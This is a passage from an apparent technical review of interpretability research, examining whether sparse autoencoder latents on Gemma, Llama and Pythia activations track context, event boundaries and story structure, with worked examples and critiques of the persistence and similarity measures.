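The result is also less relevant to time than its place in the argument suggests. It compares points that are close in activation space, but consecutive tokens are usually different words whose activations can be far apart, so their latents might change anyway. If the error is low, the decoder can still recover the gradual movement from the codes after latents switch, though a person following one latent at a time would miss it. Lubana and colleagues suggest that feature splitting may already be a sign of the problem, but splitting also affects features with no obvious connection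 to time, such as those for punctuation marks.

### How activations change over a text

Lubana and colleagues argue against a constant prior using three measurements of activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, mostly on web text. In the main experiments, the activations come from layers about halfway through the models.

For intrinsic dimension, they collected the activations at the same position in many texts, scaled each to length 1, and compared them in pairs:

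dimension = 1 / (average squared cosine similarity between pairs)

If the activations were spread evenly over four perpendicular directions, a quarter of the pairs would share a direction and have a squared similarity of 1, and the rest would have a squared similarity of 0. The average would be 1/4 and the dimension would be 4. In Gemma-2-2B, the measured dimension rose with position, staying between roughly 90 and 120 on web text and roughly 65 and 80 on simple stories.

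The artificial signal used for comparison, called a stationary surrogate, was made by shuffling the activations within each text, so that every position received a mixture of early and late ones. The surrogate's dimension stayed nearly constant, so the rise in the real data depends on where in the text the activations occur.

Autocorrelation measures how similar an activation is to earlier ones in the same text. The cosine similarity between activations 5 to 20 tokens apart varied with position as well as distance. The surrogate for this test replaced each similarity with the average for that distance, which removed the variation with position but still allowed strong correlation over time. Correlation between tokens conflicts with the prior's assumption that they are independent, while a change in that correlation over the text conflicts with its separate assumption that their distribution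 is constant.

In the third measurement, up to 80% of an activation's variance lay in the space spanned by the previous 500 activations. This is well above chance, since 500 random directions would capture about 22% on average in Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers. But random directions are a weak baseline because activations from all texts tend to vary along some of the same directions, so 500 activations from an unrelated document might also capture a large share. Comparing against such a document would show how much of the 80% comes from this particular text, but the paper's baselines are random directions and the first token.

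The measurements are good evidence that activations are neither independent nor stationary.

### Does the dimension exceed the budget?

The support-switching argument needs the local dimension to be larger than the number of active latents. The plots in Lubana and colleagues allow a rough comparison on web text:

| Model | Measured dimension | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | about 90–120 | about 20–80 in one comparison, 160–260 in another |
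| Llama-3.1-8B | about 300–500 | about 50–250 |

By these figures, the dimension exceeds the budget in Llama, but in Gemma it exceeds only the budgets of the sparser SAEs. Other plots in the same paper show much lower dimensions, below 10 for Gemma on web text and at most about 70 for Llama. The figures may differ because the average activation was subtracted first in some cases but not others. A direction common to all activations makes them more similar, which lowers the measured dimension. By the lower figures, even the sparser Gemma SAEs have more active latents than the activations have dimensions.

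A more basic difficulty is that the measure describes how activations spread out across many texts, while the proposition concerns the directions available around a single point. If activations lay along one curve that passed through 100 perpendicular directions, the measure could be close to 100, but the local dimension would be 1. The measure could also underestimate the local dimension, because it gives little weight to directions with small variance, which still count towards that dimension.

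The same gap weakens the case against constant sparsity. Suppose every text is on one of two topics at the tenth token and one of 100 topics at the hundredth, and each topic has a direction perpendicular to all the others. If all topics are equally common, the measured dimension rises from 2 to 100. Yet each activation still contains only one feature, and an SAE with K = 1 could reconstruct all of them perfectly. A rising dimension may mean that texts become more different from one another as they go on, without any one activation becoming more complex.

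The proposition's other condition, low error, is only partly met. The TopK SAE that Lubana and colleagues trained on Gemma explained 71% of the variance on stories and 78% on web text. With more than a fifth of the variance unexplained, the SAE may not represent some local directions at all, so it would not have to switch latents to cover them.

A more direct test would track reconstruction error over a text. In a related workshop paper, Lubana and colleagues report that SAEs reconstruct activations and recover concepts less well as the sequence goes on. Too small a budget of active latents (K) would produce this decline, but so would training mostly on early positions. The test should therefore use SAEs trained equally often on all positions and check whether a larger K removes the decline.

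### Independent priors and correlated codes

The codes can still be accurate even if the prior is wrong about language. A prior is what we expect before seeing the data, and the final estimate also depends on the data. For example, someone could estimate each day's temperature separately, with the same prior for every day of the year, and the estimates would still be higher in summer than in winter.

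An SAE is trained on activations to which attention has already added context. If the bakery property has a strength of 0.9 at every token, the L1 rule with λ = 1 gives 0.4 at every token, so the code is steady even though the prior is independent over time. The flickering example also depends on the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.4 instead of 1, the four values become 0.2, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.7, and the latent stays on throughout.

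Trained SAEs depart from their priors in other ways. Under the TopK prior, all latents are equally common, but real latents range from firing on a large share of tokens to firing on one token in thousands. An SAE can therefore learn a signal that incurs the penalty repeatedly, if the signal reduces the error enough.

The effect may also differ between layers. Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, separates what the context predicts from what is new at each token. When they trained it on a layer about 81% of the way through Llama, the predictable part no longer dominated. They suggest that the assumptions of standard SAEs may hold in deep layers but not in earlier ones.

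Some gaps in a latent's activity could also accurately reflect the model's activations, because attention can retrieve a fact from an earlier position. The model might store the key's location at "pocket" and leave it out of the activations for the next thirty words. An SAE that encodes each activation separately could not recover the location at those words, whatever its prior.

Comparing the latent with a linear probe for the same property at each token can help tell these cases apart. If the probe's output stays high where the latent is off, the gap comes from the SAE, and lowering λ or raising K should narrow it. If both fall at the same tokens, the model probably represents the property less strongly there.

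## Measuring how long a latent's signal lasts

Comparing a latent with a probe requires a labelled property, such as "this scene is about a bakery". Luo and colleagues tested latents without labels by following each latent's direction through the activations after it fires. They used BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 16,384 latents, about 20 of which were active on an average token. The activations came from layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs' training did not encourage latents to last.

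### Empirical persistence

Let d be a latent's decoder direction, scaled to length 1, and x the activation at some token. The projection p = d · x measures how far the activation points along that direction. It has a value at every token, whether or not the latent is active. Empirical persistence, R(τ), compares three averages of p:

R(τ) = (p at τ tokens after the latent fires − p over all tokens) / (p where the latent fires − p over all tokens)

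R(τ) = 1 means the whole rise in p is still there τ tokens later, and R(τ) = 0 means p is back at its usual level. Suppose a bakery latent's projection averages 1 over all tokens, 5 where the latent fires, and 2 at 32 tokens later. Then R(32) = (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.25, so a quarter of the rise remains.

R describes the activation, not whether the latent fires again. If the bakery latent fires only when the projection is at least 3, it is off wherever the projection is 2, even though R is 0.25. R can therefore detect a signal that continues while the latent is off, including when the sparsity rule turns it off.

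The measure can also pick up other signals, because decoder directions overlap. If a "bread" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the bakery latent, a bread value of 4 raises the bakery projection by 1, which is enough to produce the R of 0.25 in the example. R is also an average over many occasions, so later projections of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give the same R as 5, 1, 1 and 1, even though in the second case the signal usually vanishes and occasionally returns at full strength.

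### Natural and shuffled documents

Luo and colleagues computed R at distances from 1 to 512 tokens. They kept only latents that fired at least 256 times, which may exclude latents for rare events. They built a shuffled control by joining intact sentences from different documents, so the text had no continuing subject.

In natural documents, the median R was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens, while in shuffled text it fell to roughly zero well before that. The decline approximately followed a power law, with an exponent of about 0.32 for natural documents and 0.87 to 0.92 for shuffled ones, so each doubling of distance removed about 20% of the signal in natural text and 45–47% in shuffled text. The gap appeared in both models and with both kinds of SAE. This is good evidence that the directions of standard latents carry information that depends on the wider document.

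Repeated words could partly explain why R is higher in an article than in shuffled text. An article about a bakery uses the word "bakery" many times, while sentences from unrelated documents rarely repeat it. A latent that responds only to this word would have a higher R in the article, even if the model kept no information about the bakery between mentions.

Measuring R at the embedding layer, where an activation depends only on the current token and its position, would show how much repetition contributes to R. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) provides a similar baseline for whole activations by measuring their autocorrelation. At the embedding layer, this mainly reflects how much more often than chance two positions hold the same token. In the larger model Gemma-2-9B, the autocorrelation faded more slowly with distance in deep layers than in early ones. Repetition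 alone cannot explain this difference, because the tokens are the same at every layer.

### Correcting a reconstruction with past latents

Luo and colleagues also tested whether earlier latent values contain information that the SAE misses at the current token. They kept the SAE fixed and added a contribution from the code τ tokens earlier:

corrected x̂ₜ = x̂ₜ + D(w ∘ zₜ₋τ)

Here w holds one learned weight per latent, and ∘ multiplies each past latent value by its weight. If a latent has a weight of 0.07 and had a value of 5 one token ago, it adds 0.35 times its direction to the current reconstruction. The weights were fitted on 200 documents, and the error was measured on 100 others.

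| Model and SAE | Error removed, 1 token back | Error removed, further back |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.22% at 32 tokens |
| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.13% at 32 tokens |
| Gemma-2-2B, both | about 0.40% | about 0.02% at 16 tokens |

When the past latent values came from shuffled text instead, the correction made the reconstruction slightly worse. With the true context, 76% to 91% of the weights on latent values from one token earlier were positive, so most latents that had just fired were still useful in the same direction.

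The gains are very small. The BatchTopK SAE for Gemma leaves about 27% of the variance unexplained, and 0.40% of that is roughly 0.1% of the total. But a small gain doesn't rule out a long-lasting signal, because the test measures only what the SAE has missed. If a latent already has the right value at every token of a scene, its past values can't improve the reconstruction.

The shuffled-text control is also easy to beat at short distances. The previous token in the true document belongs to the same phrase as the current one, while a token from the shuffled text shares neither its phrase nor its topic. The gain at one token could therefore come from grammar or common word pairs. The gain at 32 tokens in Pythia is better evidence of lasting context, since the earlier token will often be in a different sentence.

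### How long latents stay on

Cagnetta and Acevedo measured how long the latents themselves stay active, using published SAEs for five models with between 160 million and 9 billion parameters. For each latent, they averaged the number of consecutive tokens on which it stayed active, then took the median across latents. The median rose with depth, then levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter of the layers.

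Latents that fire often have longer runs by chance. A latent that fires at random on half of all tokens has an average run of two tokens, while one that fires on 1% of them rarely has a run longer than one. Cagnetta and Acevedo therefore shuffled the token positions within each text, which leaves every latent's frequency unchanged. The growth with depth largely disappeared after shuffling, so frequency doesn't explain it.

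Attention averages across positions even in an untrained model, and shuffling positions also helps to rule this out as the cause of the growth in run length. Before a small transformer was trained on artificial sentences, its activations at different positions were already similar, and more so in deeper layers. But this similarity was equally strong at all distances, so shuffling should barely affect it. The growth in run length did depend on position, which suggests it has another cause.

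Run length underestimates persistence when a latent has brief gaps. A latent that is on for ten tokens, off for one and on for ten more has an average run of 10 instead of 21. For SAEs that encode chunks of text, *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a score that is less sensitive to such gaps. The score is the share of neighbouring chunk pairs in which a latent fires on both chunks, minus the same share for pairs from different documents. A latent that fires on every chunk scores zero, because it also fires on both chunks of every unrelated pair.

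Another experiment by Cagnetta and Acevedo shows how far a latent's firing and its signal can differ. They took long runs of highly persistent latents, removed one latent's direction from the activations in the run, and measured how much less similar those activations became to the activation at the run's last token. The similarity fell by 3–4% in the two Gemma models and by 12–13% in Pythia-160M. Removing a latent that was active at the start but did not persist changed the similarity by at most 0.7%.

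They then made the comparison with the token just after the run, where the latent was off. In Gemma-2-2B the effect shrank to 0.5% or less, but in Pythia-160M it was still about 8%. Much of the signal in Pythia therefore lasted after the latent stopped firing, and counting active tokens would not capture that part. The experiment measures only similarity between activations, so it doesn't show whether either model uses the signal.

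### The smoothness score

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, train some latents to stay similar across neighbouring tokens, and they introduced a score to compare these with standard latents. For one latent in one text, the score is its largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation:

largest value of |zₜ − zₜ₋₁| / ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖

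They average this over all latents that fire at least once in the text, and then over texts. Lower scores mean smoother latents. For standard BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, Bhalla and colleagues report scores of 0.12 to 0.14, and Luo and colleagues report 0.14 to 0.15 for SAEs they trained themselves. So on average, an active latent's steepest jump is about an eighth to a seventh as large as the change in the activation at that point.

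The score depends on a single jump per latent, so it reveals little about how long a signal lasts. Suppose the activation changes by 20 at every step:

| Latent | Values on six tokens | Largest jump | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting | 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Flickering | 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 4 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Weak flickering | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The lasting latent scores no better than the flickering one, and the weak latent appears four times smoother than either because its values are small. A longer text also gives each latent more chances for a large jump, so scores can only be compared between texts of similar length.

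The score also penalises abrupt changes, which is a problem for narrative. A latent that marks an event exactly should switch on when the event begins and off when it ends, but it would score lower than a latent that fades in and out, even if the second latent never reacts to an event boundary.

### Latents that fire on many tokens

Some latents in standard SAEs are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues argue that many of these dense latents represent something real in the model, although researchers had suspected they were a by-product of training. Two of the classes the paper describes are the strongest candidates for latents that track structure in a standard SAE.

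One class of dense latents tracks position in the text. Sun and colleagues ran Gemma-2-2B on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each and projected its activations onto each dense latent's decoder direction. They then correlated the projection with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text, and counted a latent as tracking position if the absolute rank correlation was above 0.4. Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph occur mostly before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model.

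One paragraph latent did not react when the researchers inserted extra line breaks for formatting, so it apparently responds to actual paragraph breaks and not just to the line-break character. That is closer to tracking structure than detecting punctuation is, but an event can continue into a new paragraph or end in the middle of one.

Context-binding latents, which occur mainly in the middle layers, seem more relevant to stories. They fire on long stretches of text, and what they respond to varies between texts. They come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. In one text, one latent of a layer 12 pair was active on facts about a casino, and the other was active on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Within a text, the active latent in a pair often switched when the main topic or entity changed.

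Sun and colleagues tested these pairs by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes. They gave the model at least 400 tokens of text and let it continue with and without steering. Another language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the passages that had activated one latent or the other. For the pairs they classify as context-binding, more than 75% of the changes in the judge's verdict were in the intended direction.

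For the best pairs, the judge rated 2–5% of continuations as unclear when it was given example passages from the same text, and 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. This suggests that the latents take on a meaning specific to each text, though Sun and colleagues could not rule out a single abstract property that is hard to describe.

If these latents change meaning from one text to another, an automatic label based on many texts will be vague or wrong. A study that selects latents by subject on one set of stories and tests them on another could also miss them. Their switching points might still be consistent across stories, because a pair of latents could mark a change of scene in every story while standing for different things each time. Sun and colleagues noticed the switches in examples but did not score them against marked boundaries.

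Their ablations tested other claims. In one, they removed the directions of the dense latents from activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned far fewer dense latents than the original SAE. Removing an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so density is a property of the activations and not merely of SAE training. In another, they ablated dense latents that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts, and ablating some of these changed how certain the predictions were. They report no such ablation for the position or context-binding latents. They also leave more than half of the dense latents unexplained.

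### Latents that carry information together

A signal can last longer than any single latent stays active. For example, if four latents fire one after another during a 20-token scene, each for five tokens, the group is active for the whole scene even though each latent's run is only five tokens long.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that in practice SAEs divide curved surfaces among many latents, like the ten between "bakery" and "shut" in the earlier toy case. It recommends analysing such latents as a group.

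Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for groups of latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B by counting how often latents fire on the same token. For each pair, they divided the number of tokens on which both latents fire by the number on which at least one does. If two latents fire on 100 and 50 tokens and share 30, the result is 30/120 = 0.25. They then linked the pairs with high values to form clusters.

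In one cluster, a latent fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity, and others distinguish "one of", "some of" and "all of". Their relative strengths also carry meaning, since the "some of" latent fires more strongly than the "all of" latent on "many of" but less strongly on "almost all of".

Another cluster, in GPT-2 Small, is closer to temporal structure. Its five latents fire on the characters in the last part of a web address. Most are active in different sections of that part, so their combined values indicate roughly how far along a character is. A group of latents could in principle track progress through a scene in the same way, although a web address is much shorter and more regular.

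Most latents in these clusters were still interpretable individually, and Clarke and colleagues found fewer and smaller clusters in larger dictionaries. Their method only counts latents firing on the same token, so it would miss latents that fire alternately on different tokens.

Counting how often latents fire within 16 tokens of each other can capture such groups. Luo and colleagues did this for an SAE with a built-in memory, using the values it computes before the memory is applied. For each latent, they chose the eight others whose joint firing with it most exceeded chance. They then joined a text to a new document on either the same subject or a different one. The eight partners were more active when the subject stayed the same, and this difference lasted up to 256 tokens into the new document. The difference was absent for random latents that fired equally often and smaller for the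 original latent, so in this experiment a group followed the subject better than its individual members did.

One member's past activity doesn't necessarily predict the others'. When Luo and colleagues extended the context correction to other latents in a standard BatchTopK SAE, partners that fired nearby reduced the error only slightly more than random latents with equally similar directions. Latents with the most similar directions reduced it more. The information missing from the reconstruction therefore seems to lie mostly along a latent's own direction, even where several latents share a subject.

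### Persistence and event boundaries

These measurements show that standard latents, or at least their directions, carry context that lasts beyond the current word. But R averages over events of different lengths, so it can't show whether the signal ends when an event does.

Suppose a latent fires on four occasions, with 8, 16, 24 and 32 tokens left in the event, and each time its signal stays at full strength until the event ends. After 10 tokens, three of the four signals remain, so R is 0.75. After 20 tokens it is 0.5, and after 30 it is 0.25. A signal that fades regardless of events, losing a quarter of its original strength every ten tokens, would give the same values of R.

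A researcher could distinguish these cases by averaging R separately for tokens in the same event as the latent's firing and tokens in a later event, comparing the two groups at equal distances from the firing. A signal that follows events should be strong in the first group and near zero in the second, while one that fades steadily should be about equal in both. The shuffled control can't replace this test because its breaks fall between documents, not events.

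Cagnetta and Acevedo used artificial sentences to show that a transformer can learn a signal that ends at a boundary. A tree of hidden symbols generates the 32 tokens of each sentence, and every symbol governs a span of known length. In the third layer, the symbol for tokens 1 to 4 explained 99% of the activation's variance at token 4, then 70%, 36% and 16% at the next three tokens. The signal disappeared at token 8, where the larger span containing those tokens ended. They measured this by regression on the activations, without an SAE. The spans in these sentences are also far more regular than events in a story.

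A latent's signal could end at every event boundary in a real story and still not depend on the order of the events, as with the latent for putting the key away in the two versions of the coat story.

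## Comparing latent codes with event boundaries and sentence structure

If codes track events, two tokens in the same event should have more similar codes than two tokens in different events. Lubana and colleagues tested this on whole codes rather than single latents. They compared standard SAEs with their own method, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part explained by earlier tokens and a part that is new. The ICLR 2026 version calls the method "Temporal SAE", a name Bhalla and colleagues also use for a different method.

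### How Temporal Feature Analysis works

The method encodes the activation xₜ at token t in four steps:

1. An encoder scores the current activation and all earlier ones against the dictionary D and sets negative scores to zero, which gives φ(Dᵀx) for each token.
2. An attention layer compares the current token's scores with those of each earlier token, gives every earlier token a weight, and combines the earlier scores accordingly. The result is the predictive code cₜ. It is dense, because nothing limits how many of its entries are active.
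3. The decoder turns the predictive code into Dcₜ. A TopK or BatchTopK rule then encodes what remains of the activation as a sparse novel code nₜ.
4. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the sum of the two codes.

In symbols, with φ(Dᵀxₜ) as the query that sets the attention weights:

cₜ = attention(φ(Dᵀx₁), …, φ(Dᵀxₜ₋₁); φ(Dᵀxₜ))

nₜ = σ(Dᵀ(xₜ − Dcₜ))

x̂ₜ = D(cₜ + nₜ)

Training minimises ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λR(nₜ), so the sparsity penalty applies only to the novel code nₜ. The prior now treats only the new information at each token as independent over time. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this is still an assumption.

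Suppose again that an activation has two numbers, for "bakery" and "shut", and that the dictionary has one latent for each. The two earlier activations were (3, 0) and (3, 1), and the current one is (3, 2). If attention weights the earlier tokens equally and changes nothing else, the predictive code, which is the part carried over from context, is (3, 0.5). The remainder is (0, 1.5), so the novel code needs only the "shut" latent.

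The word "predictive" is slightly misleading because the method uses the current activation to help choose the weights, so it does not forecast that activation from the past alone.

The predictive and novel codes mostly use different latents from the same dictionary. In Gemma-2-2B, about 2,000 latents contributed to the predictive code, and about 8,000 others contributed mainly to the novel code. Across a text, the predictive code varied in about 20 to 30 effective dimensions, compared with roughly 400 for the novel code. Many of the predictive code's latents therefore rise and fall together, so the code is easier to study as a path through a few dimensions than as a list of separate latents.

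### Reconstruction and training

The main experiments use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The preprint's main text gives layer 15, but the published version's appendix lists layer 12 for Gemma and layer 15 for Llama. Lubana and colleagues trained every SAE themselves on a billion tokens because existing SAEs gave "wildly inconsistent" results, so their findings about standard SAEs may not hold for all of other researchers' SAEs.

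Temporal Feature Analysis explained about as much of the variance as the best standard SAEs:

| Method | Stories | Web text | Program code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 60% | 69% | 65% |
| TopK SAE | 71% | 78% | 75% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 72% | 79% | 75% |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 73% | 79% | 75% |
| Predictive part trained alone | 29% | 40% | 33% |

The results are similar for normalised squared error. On stories, the error was 0.139 for Temporal Feature Analysis and 0.152 for the BatchTopK SAE. On program code, the BatchTopK SAE was slightly better, at 0.149 compared with 0.152 for Temporal Feature Analysis.

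Within the full method, the predictive code supplied 76% of the reconstruction's length on stories but explained only 11% of the variance by itself. The novel code explained 64%. A nearly constant part of the activation adds length without explaining variance, so the predictive code probably contains much of what all activations have in common. The novel code contains most of what distinguishes one activation from another.

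Luo and colleagues got worse results when they trained the method with 16,384 latents and the same number of training tokens as their other SAEs. It explained 91% of the variance in Pythia-160M, compared with 94% for a BatchTopK SAE, and 62% in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 73%. They also object to its size, since the attention module adds about 1.07 billion parameters, as many as four square matrices with 16,384 rows would contain. This makes the method 43 times as large as a standard SAE for Pythia and 15 times as large for Gemma.

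Using the same number of training tokens may favour the smaller SAEs, since a module with a billion parameters could need more training. The module might also be larger than necessary. Lubana and colleagues report that reconstruction stayed about as good when they reduced the dimensions inside the attention layer, which fits the low effective dimension of the predictive code. Density is a harder problem for interpretation. In Luo and colleagues' versions, the combined code had about 2,700 active entries per token for Pythia and 3,700 for Gemma. When the decoder could use only the 20 largest contributions, the explained variance fell to 24% for Pythia and 29% for Gemma.

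Training can also fail. The novel code dominates at first, because reconstructing an activation is easier than predicting it from context. As the dictionary improves, training goes through a chaotic phase, and then the predictive code normally takes over. In some runs, however, the novel code suddenly took over again and left the predictive code useless. This was rare with Gemma but frequent with Llama, until Lubana and colleagues replaced TopK with BatchTopK. They suggest preventing the competition by training the predictive code to reconstruct the activation and the novel code to reconstruct only the remainder.

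This failure makes the earlier result from a deep layer of Llama, where the novel code came to dominate, harder to interpret. Lubana and colleagues think that deep layers discard context to produce the next token. But the same pattern appears in failed runs at other layers, so the cause could be training rather than the activations. Retraining with the proposed two-part loss would help decide between these explanations.

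### Similarity within and across events

To test whether latent codes follow event boundaries, Lubana and colleagues gave GPT-5 three examples and had it write 50 stories, mostly under 150 tokens, with sudden changes of event. GPT-5 also marked the events, and the researchers checked by eye that the boundaries matched their intuitions. For each story, they subtracted the average code and computed the cosine similarity between the codes at every pair of tokens. If a code follows events, similarity should be high for pairs within an event and low for pairs across events.

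The score is the difference between the two averages. For example, "Ruth baked. Rain fell." has four words, not counting the full stops. The first two form one event and the last two another. Codes A and B each have one latent that marks the baking and one that marks nouns. The baking latent is stronger in code A, and the noun latent is stronger in code B.

| Word | Code A (baking, noun) | A minus its average | Code B (baking, noun) | B minus its average |
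|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | (3, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1, 3) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| baked | (3, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) | (0.5, −1.5) |
| Rain | (0, 1) | (−1.5, 0.5) | (0, 3) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| fell | (0, 0) | (−1.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, −1.5) |

Every centred vector has a squared length of 2.5. In code A, the similarity of "Ruth" and "baked" is (1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / 2.5 = 0.8, and the similarity of "Rain" and "fell" is the same. The four pairs across events have similarities of −0.8, −1, −1 and −0.8, which average −0.9. The score is 0.8 − (−0.9) = 1.7.

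In code B, both pairs within events have a similarity of −0.8. The pairs across events have similarities of 0.8, −1, −1 and 0.8, which average −0.1. The score is −0.8 − (−0.1) = −0.7. Code B fails badly by this measure, even though its baking latent, like code A's, is active on exactly the two words of the baking event.

In the experiment, the predictive code was much more similar within events than across them. The novel code and the standard SAEs generally had low similarity between any two tokens, although example maps for the SAE with an L1 penalty show high similarity throughout a story. This is good evidence that events do not dominate standard codes but, as code B shows, not that standard SAEs lack latents for events. The context-binding latents described by Sun and colleagues are candidates, since they often switch when a text's main topic changes.

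A direct test of this would score each latent separately on the same 50 stories, using precision and recall. Bhalla and colleagues plotted latents individually for their own temporally trained SAE. They joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, and followed the eight most active latents. Different latents switched on and off at the joins, but some kept firing in later, unrelated texts. Averaging the similarity of whole codes would hide this difference between latents.

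Distance also distorts the score because tokens in the same event are usually closer together than tokens in different events. Suppose similarity falls from 1 by 0.3 for each token of distance and nothing happens at the boundary. With four tokens and a boundary in the middle, pairs within an event are one token apart and have a similarity of 0.7. Pairs across events are one, two, two and three tokens apart, with an average similarity of 0.4. The score is therefore 0.3, even though the code changes steadily and doesn't shift at the boundary. As with empirical persistence, comparing pairs at equal distances would remove this effect, as would moving the boundaries to random places and checking that the score falls.

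The similarity maps offer some evidence against simple drift. They show blocks that seem to line up with events, whereas a drifting code would produce a smooth band around the diagonal. Readers can draw these maps for any story with a version of the tool hosted on Neuronpedia. But most of this evidence is visual, and the boundaries in these stories are easy to find. In the paper's example, two girls are looking at the stars until one opens a laptop and the text turns into Python code. The vocabulary, format and topic all change at once, much as they do at the boundary between two documents.

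GPT-5 both wrote and labelled the stories, so the labels may match patterns in GPT-5's writing more closely than they match the event boundaries readers perceive. A more demanding test would use boundaries marked by people in ordinary fiction, especially in stories where one event leads into the next without a change of topic.

### Paths through a story

For a more qualitative test, Lubana and colleagues used stories of up to 100 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They mapped each token's code in three dimensions using UMAP, which tries to keep similar points close together. Connecting the points in text order gives a path through the story.

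They measured how winding each path was with tortuosity. One common form of this measure divides a path's length by the straight-line distance between its ends, so a straight path scores 1 and a winding one scores higher. For one story, in which a baby finds a case of jewels and wraps it up for his parents, the values were:

| Representation | Tortuosity |
|---|---|
| Raw activations | 76.9 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 108.6 |
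| TopK SAE | 86.9 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 1,069 |
| Novel code | 98.2 |
| Predictive code | 2.8 |

The predictive path is far straighter than the others, but the raw activations are also very winding, so a TopK SAE that scores 86.9 has added little winding. The BatchTopK value is weak evidence because, if the measure depends on the distance between a path's ends, a path that happens to finish near its start gets a huge score. UMAP can also distort long distances, so the length of a path on the map may not match the change in the code.

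Standard SAEs placed the story's seven occurrences of "and" near one another, even though they belong to different moments. Clustering the standard codes also grouped related words from across the story, whereas clustering the predictive codes produced groups that roughly matched successive events. Two further stories gave similar results, as did a rerun on Llama-3.1-8B, though the SAEs for Llama had not finished training.

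Lubana and colleagues then asked whether each code resembled the slowly or the quickly changing part of the activations. They separated the two parts with a Fourier transform, setting the cutoff at a tenth of the highest frequency that a sequence of tokens can carry. The slow part contains cycles of about 20 tokens or longer and holds about half of the signal. For each part and each code, they built a table of similarities between tokens, then compared the tables using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 for tables with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones.

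| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictive code | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Standard SAE codes reflect fast changes more strongly, but a similarity of 0.35 means they also reflect some of the slow signal. The comparison doesn't include the raw activations. If these also scored higher on the fast part, the standard SAEs might be reproducing the balance in their input. A high score on the slow part doesn't show that a code tracks events, because a topic that lasts for the whole story also changes slowly.

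### How much smoothness comes from averaging

The predictive code is smooth partly by construction, because it combines information from earlier tokens and neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their past. If the attention weights were equal, the code at token 52 would average 51 earlier tokens, and 50 of those would also be in the average for token 51. The one new token would have a weight of about 2%, so the code could barely change from one token to the next.

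Averaging could also explain how the predictive code responds to noise. Lubana and colleagues added random noise to the activations before encoding them. As the noise increased, the blocks in the predictive code's similarity maps merged into larger ones. Its reconstruction also worsened more slowly than that of standard SAEs, whose explained variance fell to about zero. The researchers interpret the merging blocks as evidence of events within larger events. But independent noise at different tokens partly cancels out in any average, so an averaged code should be somewhat robust to it.

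Attention can still do more than take a plain average, because its weights can shift abruptly when a new event begins. The learned weights formed blocks that seemed to match parts of events. The predictive part trained alone also produced blocks, but its paths were more winding and its clusters less clear than those of the full method, so attention over the past was not enough to produce the straightest paths. This comparison is only suggestive, because the predictive part alone reconstructed activations much less accurately.

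The smooth paths also appeared when the input was program code, which has no plot. So the smoothness may reflect sections of any structured text, and linking it to narrative requires a comparison with marked events.

A fairer comparison would average the standard codes too. Luo and colleagues did this with a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, on sequences that joined exam questions from different subjects. At each token, they updated a running average of the codes, giving fixed weights to the previous average and the current code. They then used a linear probe to identify the subject from all the latents and measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

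| Share kept from the previous token | AUC for subject | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 73% |
| 50% | 0.85 | 58% |
| 90% | 0.91 | 25% |
| 99% | 0.87 | 9% |

The standard codes already contained information about the subject, and averaging made it easier to read but removed detail about the current token. Retraining the decoder recovered only part of that detail, raising the explained variance to 33% when the share was 90%. Temporal Feature Analysis avoids this loss by keeping the detail in the novel code. Its advantage may therefore come partly from separating slow information from fast, rather than from finding information that standard SAEs miss.

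Luo and colleagues also repeated part of the similarity test on one sequence of four sentences from different exam subjects. BatchTopK and Matryoshka codes showed almost no blocks, which agrees with the earlier result for standard SAEs. For the slowest latents in their own SAE with a built-in memory, similarity within subjects exceeded similarity across subjects by only 0.03 before the values accumulated over tokens, and by 0.57 afterwards. The latents and text were the same, so accumulating weak signals can produce a large gap. One spliced sequence is a narrow test, and its boundaries separate subjects, not events in a story.

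### Garden-path sentences

Sentence structure provides a test at a shorter scale. A garden-path sentence leads readers towards an interpretation that later words rule out. In "The old man the boat", most readers first take "the old man" to be a person, but "man" is the verb, and the sentence means that old people operate the boat.

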